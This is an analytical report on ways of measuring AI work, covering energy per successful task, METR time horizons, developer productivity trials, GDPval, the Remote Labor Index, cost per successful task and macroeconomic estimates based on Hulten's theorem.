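The inverse of accuracy per joule is the energy spent per task solved, including the energy spent on failures. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which plan, use tools and try again when something fails. In one case, an agent failed twice and succeeded on its third attempt, using 487 J over 21 calls to the model. Reporting energy per call would give 23 J, and counting only the successful attempt would give 159 J. Ranking models by energy per success instead of energy per goal attempted changed the winner in 6 of 14 rankings. One model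 finished all 30 of its goals in a test without getting any of them right, so its energy per success was undefined.

### Which joules to count

Even energy per success depends on which equipment the researchers meter. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but 0.10 if it counts only the active AI chips. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of energy per AI task and records what each one included. Of the 132 that gave a usable value, 127 counted the AI chips and 112 counted the rest of the server. Only one fully counted machines kept idle for busy periods.

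Bahi also adjusted the estimates so that they all counted the same equipment. Estimates for a short chat answer still differed by a factor of 100, mostly because they covered models of very different sizes and used different methods. Five estimates for comparable large chat services agreed to within a factor of 1.8. The adjustment raises Google's narrower figure to 0.17 watt-hours, still short of its broader figure of 0.24, partly because the narrower one came from unusually busy machines in efficient data centres.

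Saad-Falcon and colleagues metered only the AI chip, or the graphics part of Apple's chip. That is fair for comparing chips, but it leaves out a data centre's cooling and the rest of a personal computer. The B200 was 1.4 times better per watt than the M4 Max on the same models, a smaller gap than between Google's two figures. When Panigrahy and colleagues metered only the agent program and left out the server running the model, they captured about 5% of the energy.

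The problem also arises in theory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) considers a machine that stores what it learns in blank memory. In principle, storing takes almost no energy, but wiping used memory requires an unavoidable minimum. If the memory arrives blank and the energy used to wipe it isn't counted, the machine's learning per joule has no upper limit. The paper concludes that such figures can be compared only when the boundary for counting energy is stated. Leaving BERT's training out of DistilBERT's compute total is a similar omission.

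### From a ratio to a national total

Dunnmon and colleagues turn intelligence per watt into a quantity for a whole country, Gross Domestic Intelligence (GDI):

GDI = intelligence per watt × min(*P*_A, *P*_C)

*P*_A is the power the grid can deliver to AI, and *P*_C is the power the country's AI chips would draw at full use. The formula takes the smaller of the two because running AI requires both chips and electricity.

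They argue that China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips, while the United States has the chips but can't connect new data centres to the grid fast enough. They propose using the 70–80 million American personal computers that already contain AI chips. These machines would answer easy questions and send hard ones to data centres. They estimate that this would add 30–40% to the country's capacity for running AI and multiply GDI by two to four for single-question chat and reasoning. To encourage local use, they recommend tax breaks for companies that run models on users' devices, efficiency standards for connecting to the grid, and government purchasing rules that favour local AI. They would also keep export controls on advanced chips.

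Despite its name, GDI measures capacity, not a flow of output like GDP. A laptop that sits idle all day adds as much to *P*_C as one in constant use.

The units are also a problem, because accuracy per watt multiplied by watts gives accuracy multiplied by the number of machines that can run at once, regardless of how quickly they work. With one gigawatt, the Apple chips in the terminal test would have a GDI of about 1.27 million, compared with 345,000 for the H100s. Yet the Apple chips would solve about 57,000 tasks a second, compared with 173,000 for the H100s. Dunnmon and colleagues say that intelligence per watt should be compared at a fixed response time, since slower chips can otherwise look better, but their formula doesn't include one. Accuracy per joule multiplied by power would give correct answers per second, a rate of output, but would still count easy and hard answers equally.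 Zeinali and colleagues address this by weighting answers by their net dollar value.

The estimated gain from personal computers also depends less on the computers than it seems. If capacity rises by 30–40% and GDI at least doubles, intelligence per watt has to rise by a factor of at least 1.4, and about three at the top of the range. Most of that rise would come from giving easy questions to smaller models. Data centres can also run those models, and they get more accuracy per watt from the same model.

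The case for sending each question to the smallest model that can handle it is stronger than the case for GDI. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, in which a system chose the right model for 80% of queries and sent the rest to the large model. This used 64% less energy than sending every query to the large model, and the answers were equally good. They attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, not to the local chips, so a provider that already uses small models for easy questions would save less. Using personal computers also gives access to power that homes and offices already have, more privacy, and some protection if a data centre fails.

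## Can AI work be counted in hours of human labour?

Counting correct answers gives a ten-second question the same weight as a ten-hour job. Weighting each task by the time a skilled person would need avoids that problem. Hours also have a natural zero and can be added, unlike points on a capability index. The best-known figure in hours is the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks a model can manage, though people often misread it as an amount of work.

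### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in early 2026, has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded.

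About four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. In a research note, METR (2026), one of the method's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's value instead.

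Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and METR estimates *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The larger *β* is, the faster the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for its index, but with a difficulty inferred from scores instead of the logarithm of human time.

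The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, or *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. Those values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in early 2026. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can therefore give it tasks only about a tenth as long as someone who accepts a 50% success rate.

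METR puts GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, at a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore does not mean that GPT-5 has a 50% chance on each one.

### How reliable the figures are

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, GPT-4 had one of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.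 From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months.

In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its 1.1 suite. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data on the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

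The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The working-week figure therefore depends heavily on how well METR knows the length of those tasks.

The uncertainty is large even below 16 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR also found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. When it excluded the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of those tasks.

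A longer horizon does not always mean a better model. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

A small number of tasks also makes the measure easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a company that trained its model on similar work could have lengthened the model's horizon substantially, perhaps without intending to.

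The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

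That analysis did not vary the choice of tasks, which has a larger effect on the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for models and compared this with how long it took people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

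### Horizons on other kinds of work

METR's figures mostly describe software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. For visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, METR's research note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. The note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

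Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also wide for ordinary technical work. Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam's numbers imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

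Naam had to estimate the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch's index, so the ratios are rough. Part of the gap may also arise because METR times people who are new to a project, who it says probably need longer than someone who does such work every day. An employee who knows the code might need one hour for a job that takes an outsider three, so the same success would count as one hour inside the company and three on METR's scale. This difference alone could hardly explain a factor of 33. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

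### Difficulty is not quantity

METR's explanation of what counts as a task shows why a time horizon cannot measure output. METR treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one within the hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where extra people would help much less because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

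A time horizon therefore measures capability, which a model has even when nobody uses it. A model with a horizon of only 30 minutes can still produce a great deal. If it correctly answers a million support tickets that would each take a person ten minutes, it does the equivalent of about 167,000 hours of human work.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may take well under two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

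Doubling a model's time horizon also doesn't double the work that people can hand over. METR explains in a research note that a better model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, which it estimates would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of those tasks were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

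### From task-hours to hours saved

Multiplying the number of tasks that AI completed by the time a person would have needed for each gives a total in task-hours. This is the formula *N* × *p* × *v* from the beginning of this report, with the worth of a task, *v*, measured in hours of human labour.

Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 tasks in a month, each of which would take an employee two hours. The system succeeds on 70% of them, so it has done 1,400 task-hours of work. But the employees save only 750 hours, because they spend half an hour reviewing each result (500 hours in total) and another half hour cleaning up after each of the 300 failures (150 hours).

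This assumes that employees would otherwise have done all 1,000 tasks. People often ask AI for things they would not have bothered to do themselves, such as a third version of a chart or a summary of a meeting that everyone attended. If employees would have done only 600 of the tasks, and the success rate on those was also 70%, the system replaced 840 hours of their work. Employees still had to review all 1,000 results and clean up after the 300 failures.

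| | Employees would have done all 1,000 tasks | Employees would have done only 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Work replaced | 1,400 hours | 840 hours |
| Review | −500 hours | −500 hours |
| Clean-up | −150 hours | −150 hours |
| Hours saved | 750 | 190 |

The other 400 tasks may still have been worth doing. A company might be glad to have tests that nobody had time to write for its old code. But those tests add to what the company has without freeing any of its employees' time.

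Small errors in the inputs change the hours saved much more than the gross total. If the success rate is 60% instead of 70%, the gross total falls from 1,400 task-hours to 1,200, but the saving in the right-hand column falls from 190 hours to 20. If the success rate stays at 70% but an employee familiar with the work would have needed only an hour and a half per task, the company loses 20 hours. A total based on METR's human times could easily contain an error of that size, since those times come from people new to the project.

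The calculation also assumes that half an hour of review catches every mistake. If reviewers miss some, the clean-up comes later and probably takes longer.

### Estimating hours saved from real use

A company's records can show how many tasks its employees gave to AI and, with some effort, how long they spent on prompting and checking. But someone has to estimate how long the same employees would have needed without AI, and whether they would have done the work at all.

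One approach uses transcripts of people working with AI. A person or another AI model reads what the user asked for and what the system produced, estimates how long the job would have taken without AI, and subtracts the time the user spent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts among the methods METR has been exploring. This approach can cover large amounts of real work without asking people to change how they do it.

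The estimate of how long a task would take by hand is the weak point. METR compared its own researchers' estimates of task length with the times people later recorded. About 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of what METR considers the true length, so a task estimated at two hours could easily take half an hour or eight hours. Over thousands of transcripts, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but a consistent bias remains. In the example above, overestimating each task by half an hour was enough to turn a loss into an apparent saving.

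Researchers can also ask the users, as in the survey of 9,000 workers that OpenAI cites. Users know their work better than anyone reading a transcript, but they too have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. A controlled trial can measure that time.

### Trials with software developers

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them faster, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

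The trial covered a small group of experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, so it is poor evidence about how AI affects developers now. It is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports. If experienced professionals can't tell whether a tool saved them time on their own projects, users surveyed about how many hours they saved may be wrong even about whether they saved time or lost it.

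In August 2025, METR started a larger trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the trial didn't measure the 18 hours AI would have saved on each. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

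Working time had become harder to record. Developers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count towards each. Some also said the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests they had written, so the same number of hours did not always produce equal output.

METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its figures, and the selection of tasks supports this, but how much larger is hard to tell. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the results, giving the missing work as much weight as the observed work and choosing values that favour large gains, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. But this estimate extrapolates from the developers and tasks that METR observed, and the people who rely most on AI may be very different.

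The same problem may have affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out of the study tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. So the average slowdown across all the developers' work may have been smaller than 19%.

Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from choosing what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

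Because METR counted only active human time, hours that the AI spent working alone did not distort the comparison. Everyone had an AI model, so nobody had to work without AI, the requirement that had driven developers away from the earlier trial. But this design means that the pilot measures the gain from a better model and cannot show how many hours either model saved compared with working without AI.

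## Can AI work be counted in money?

Task-hours count an hour of a lawyer's work the same as an hour of a shipping clerk's, although employers pay much more for the lawyer's. Multiplying the hours by the wage for that work turns them into dollars, which can be compared with the cost of running the model. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval is the best-known measure built this way.

### Professional tasks at the median wage

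*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the mainly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product made by an expert, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its product with the human one without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

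OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, along with results for seven models. The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human product 47.6% of the time. That was in October 2025, and newer models do better. In Zeinali and colleagues' results, GLM 5.2 won or tied on 128 of the same 220 tasks (58%), although an AI judge made those comparisons. OpenAI did not report a GDPval score for its GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

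The dollar value of a task is the time an expert would need multiplied by the median hourly wage in the expert's occupation. Half the 220 tasks are worth less than $175, but the average is $398 because a few long ones are worth thousands. The models' win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. A model that wins half the tasks has therefore probably done less than half the work, measured in dollars.

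GDPval's requests also contain more information than many real ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data in a file, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to colleagues or using a company's own software.

### Freelance projects at the price charged

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues used the prices of real projects instead of wages in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They bought most of their material from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, paying $41 on average for a copy of a past project. The index has 240 projects, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The freelancers reported each project's original time and cost, which averaged 28.9 hours and $633. The original costs totaled $143,991.

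An AI agent gets the brief and input files and must deliver the finished project. Three evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators pass.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the brief specified eight minutes. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the best result would have risen from 6 completed projects to about 99.

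The automation rate counts projects, so it can differ widely from the completed projects' share of the total value. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok 4's were worth $858 and Sonnet 4.5's $1,280. Half of the projects cost $200 or less. If Fable 5.2 had completed only projects from that cheaper half, they would be worth at most 14% of the total value.

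Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if each project goes to whoever can complete it at the lowest cost. Suppose an agent completes a $600 project for $10 and fails at a $400 project, which then goes to a freelancer. The pair now costs $410 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 59%. The formula leaves out the cost of the failed attempt and the time someone spent finding out it failed.

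The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. A similar level of agreement would be much stronger evidence at an automation rate of 41%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

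In tests run at about the same time, GPT-5 had a 39% win rate on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The projects were longer than the GDPval tasks and involved much more video, audio and design. Both benchmarks measure "economically valuable" work, so a company would need to know which one resembled its own work before using either number.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that benchmarks should not choose tasks by their share of GDP. It defends its own narrow range of fields by predicting that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can afford the best models. That range makes sense for an investor who wants to know where those models will earn money. It is less useful for estimating how much of today's office work AI could do, and GDPval's tasks come closer to representing that work. The best model scored 12% on GDPx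 when the benchmark was released in November 2026.

### What a successful task costs

A company usually wants to know what its own AI spending bought, which benchmarks don't measure. In July 2026, OpenAI proposed a scorecard for this called "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". It covers how much useful work AI completes, what each successful task costs, how often people can depend on the result, and whether each dollar buys more work as usage grows.

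Only the second question comes with a formula:

cost per successful task = full cost / number of tasks that met the required standard

The full cost of AI work includes employees' time, review, retries and rework as well as the AI bill. Counting these costs can reverse a comparison based on the AI bill alone. For example, if a company wants summaries of 1,000 contracts and an employee spends $10 worth of time checking each one, the checking alone costs $10,000.

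| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill | $200 | $3,000 |
| Checking | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Summaries that met the standard | 600 | 900 |
| AI bill per successful summary | $0.33 | $3.33 |
| Full cost per successful summary | $17.00 | $14.44 |

The expensive model costs 15 times as much to run, but the company pays less for each good summary because it spends less on checking summaries that turn out to be bad.

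Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GDPval. An expert's time on a task cost $361 on average, while GPT-5 cost 474 times less, or about 76 cents. But somebody also had to review the result, which took 109 minutes and cost $86. They calculated the expected cost if an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the whole task by hand whenever the attempt isn't good enough:

expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

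Here *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of the review, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the cost of doing the task by hand. For GPT-5 this comes to about $307, so doing the task by hand costs only 1.18 times as much. GPT-4o was much cheaper to run, but its win rate was 12.5%, so using it cost more than doing everything by hand.

With these averages, a model has to succeed about 24% of the time for the savings to cover the cost of the reviews. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about four times cheaper, because an expert would still review every result. Larger savings would require faster reviews, or enough trust in the model to skip some of them.

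The calculation probably understates the savings from repeated use, since reviewers get faster with practice, and it leaves out the review that human work often needs too. But it also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. These made up roughly 2% of all its outputs. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task in this calculation, but the saving would disappear if reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten and each missed result cost $30,000.

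OpenAI has an obvious interest in how customers do this calculation. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) describes the scorecard as a response to companies that were questioning their AI bills and moving work to cheaper models. The formula gives those companies a reason to keep paying for expensive ones. OpenAI also uses the scorecard to promote its GPT-5.6 models, citing a coding benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%, compared with 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at an estimated 36.2% lower cost. That comparison includes only the price of the model, not the employee time and review that OpenAI tells its customers to count.

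The formula is sound, and a customer can check it against its own records. GDPval's figures support the argument behind it, although they also come from OpenAI. But the result depends heavily on the standard the work must meet. If the company in the example accepted rougher summaries, and 950 of the cheap model's 1,000 passed, the cost per success would fall from $17.00 to $10.74 even though the work was no better.

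"Useful Intelligence per Dollar" also has no unit of its own. A support team would measure resolved issues per dollar and a legal team reviewed contracts per dollar, and nobody can add the two. OpenAI says companies should compare the cost of a success with the value it creates, but gives no method for estimating that value. Whether a $14.44 summary is worth the money depends on whether someone, such as a lawyer, needs it and reads it.

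### Net value per joule

Zeinali and colleagues do put a value on each success, using GDPval's tasks and wages. For each task they calculate

net value = *Y* × *H* × *W* − *C*

where *Y* is 1 if the AI's product wins or ties against the expert's and 0 if it loses, *H* is the number of hours the expert took, *W* is the median hourly wage in the occupation, and *C* is the cost of running the AI. A failure therefore has a negative value. They add up the net values, giving more weight to tasks from larger sectors and occupations, and divide by the energy used on all attempts, including the failures. The result is in dollars per megajoule (MJ), and one megajoule is about 0.28 kilowatt-hours.

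Another measure is time saved per joule. For each win or tie, the time saved is the expert's hours minus the time the AI took. Failures save no time but still use energy.

The five models they compared rank very differently by value per task and by value per joule:

| Model | Value of work per task | Running cost per task | Energy per task | Net value per MJ | Hours saved per MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
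| GLM 5.2 | $74.19 | $1.92 | 0.430 MJ | $168 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $67.81 | $4.12 | 0.516 MJ | $123 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41.38 | $0.86 | 0.097 MJ | $418 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $39.73 | $1.98 | 0.137 MJ | $276 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35.88 | $1.12 | 0.103 MJ | $336 | 8.3 |

GLM 5.2 produced the most valuable work, but Gemma 4 31B produced about 2.5 times as much net value per joule. The better model for a company depends on whether it runs out of energy or tasks first. With 430 MJ and an unlimited supply of similar tasks, GLM 5.2 could attempt 1,000 and produce about $72,000 of net value, while Gemma could attempt about 4,400 and produce $180,000.

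If the company has only 1,000 tasks, Gemma produces about $40,500. It saves 93 kilowatt-hours, worth $14 at 15 cents each, but produces almost $32,000 less net value. Most companies are probably closer to this second case. Zeinali and colleagues recommend looking at total value as well as value per joule, but they also propose economic return per joule as an objective for improving models. Used alone, that objective would favour a model that fails at difficult and valuable tasks as long as it uses little energy on them.

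The "net" value here also doesn't subtract the cost of expert review, as Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge. The average review in GDPval cost $86, which is more than GLM 5.2's net value of $72 per task. Reviews might cost less in this study because its experts recorded shorter working times, but even at half the price they would take away about 60% of the net value.

The AI judge in this study was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Human experts checked 32 of its verdicts on GLM 5.2 and agreed with 23, or 72%. With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. If the judge and the experts had each passed 58% of the products at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so the judge was probably doing better than chance. In GDPval, two human experts agreed with each other about as often, giving the same verdict 71% of the time.

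Disagreement this large matters less for the average over 220 tasks than for a single occupation, which has only five. GLM 5.2 had its highest net value per joule in computer and mathematical work, but that category consists of five software development tasks, and the 95% interval runs from $236 to $770 per megajoule. Even running the same model twice changed the verdict on 22% of tasks.

### Whose wages and whose time?

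All these dollar figures are based on what people charge or earn for the work, which may be far from what the result is worth to the person who receives it. A report that takes an analyst ten hours at $50 an hour counts as $500 whether it prevents a bad investment or nobody reads it. If the analyst is slow and takes 20 hours, an AI that writes an equally good report gets credit for $1,000.

Wage differences greatly affect the totals. In personal care and service work, a success by GLM 5.2 replaced 3.4 hours of expert time and counted as $58, while in software development a success replaced 3.7 hours and counted as $235. Using average instead of median wages would have raised the value of GLM 5.2's work from $74.19 to $85.57 per task. An hour of human work is worth about $54 in GDPval's cost analysis but about $22 in the Remote Labor Index, where freelancers reported their own prices.

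The hours are also uncertain. In GDPval, experts estimated how long their tasks would take, and colleagues checked the estimates. The median for the 220 published tasks was 5 hours. Zeinali and colleagues collected new times for the same tasks and got a median of 2.3 hours. Using the new times could therefore cut the estimated value of a typical task by about half.

Prices also go out of date. Most of the projects with known dates in the Remote Labor Index are from the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation. AI is also changing the market those prices came from. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. If AI makes some kinds of work very cheap, old prices will overstate what clients would now pay.

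### Where the bar is, and who sets it

Each of these measures gives full credit above some threshold and none below it. That is reasonable for a customer who can't use a half-finished animation, but in many other cases it hides most of the differences in quality. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to look again at GPT-5's losing products, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. At that rate, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% if the threshold were usable work, compared with 39% for matching an expert.

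A stricter standard can instead undervalue AI work. If a dollar measure used Epoch's employee standard as its threshold, it would value the work of all six models Hong tested at zero, although staff could presumably have used parts of it.

The choice of expert matters as much as the standard. GLM 5.2's net value per joule was 70% lower when it was compared with experts who had used AI than with experts who had not. Zeinali and colleagues separated the effect of the experts' products from the effect of their hours. When they compared GLM 5.2 with the assisted experts' products but kept the unassisted experts' hours, the figure fell by 59%. When they kept the verdicts from the comparison with unassisted experts' products and changed only the hours, it fell by 49%. The two reductions overlap because a task that GLM 5.2 no longer wins earns nothing, however long the expert took.

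The effects of the baseline and the threshold can also compound. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 four times on every task, for a total of $7.92 per task, and then varied how many of the four attempts had to win or tie for the task to count.

| Attempts that must win or tie | Value per task, compared with unassisted experts | Value per task, compared with experts who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | $93.42 | $35.11 |
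| At least 2 of 4 | $81.58 | $27.70 |
| At least 3 of 4 | $71.53 | $7.71 |
| All 4 | $57.12 | $3.48 |

The same four sets of products are worth $93.42 or $3.48 per task, a 27-fold difference. The top row suits a company that can cheaply pick out the best of four attempts. The bottom row is a better fit when nobody will check the work and the system has to succeed every time. In that case, if the company's staff already use AI, GLM 5.2 costs more to run than its work is worth.

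Even the right-hand column will soon be out of date. The assisted experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 through an ordinary chat window. Experts with newer models would probably produce better work in less time, and GLM 5.2's unchanged products would then be worth even less.

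## Do task values add up to economic gain?

A dollar value for each task doesn't show how much richer a country becomes when AI does the work. To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists usually rely on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one kind of work becomes cheaper, the productivity of the economy rises by roughly

gain = share of output × cost saving

Suppose customer support makes up 5% of a country's output and AI cuts its cost by 30%. The gain is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5% of output. Out of every $100 of output, the country used to spend $5 on support. It now gets the same support for $3.50, so $1.50 worth of labor and equipment can produce something else.

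The gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The theorem is popular because it requires little information. Economists don't have to trace which industries buy support, because in an efficient market the price already reflects what a little more or less of it is worth to buyers. But the theorem assumes that markets are efficient and that the change is small.

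### Estimates from 0.66% to 20%

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to calculate that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, but assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI on only 23% of those within the decade, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives the 0.66% gain.

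In November 2025, Anthropic used the same theorem and got a figure more than 16 times as large. Its model Claude estimated from 100,000 of its own conversations with users that AI had cut the time per task by about 80%. Anthropic weighted these savings by what US employers pay for each kind of work, and counted no saving on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. It also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years. On this basis, labour productivity, which is output per hour, would grow an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. That corresponds to about 11% more TFP over the decade. The conversations did not show how long people spent checking and correcting Claude's work afterwards.

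Two months later, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and allowed for tasks that Claude got wrong. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year for the chat service and 1.0 for companies that build Claude into their own software.

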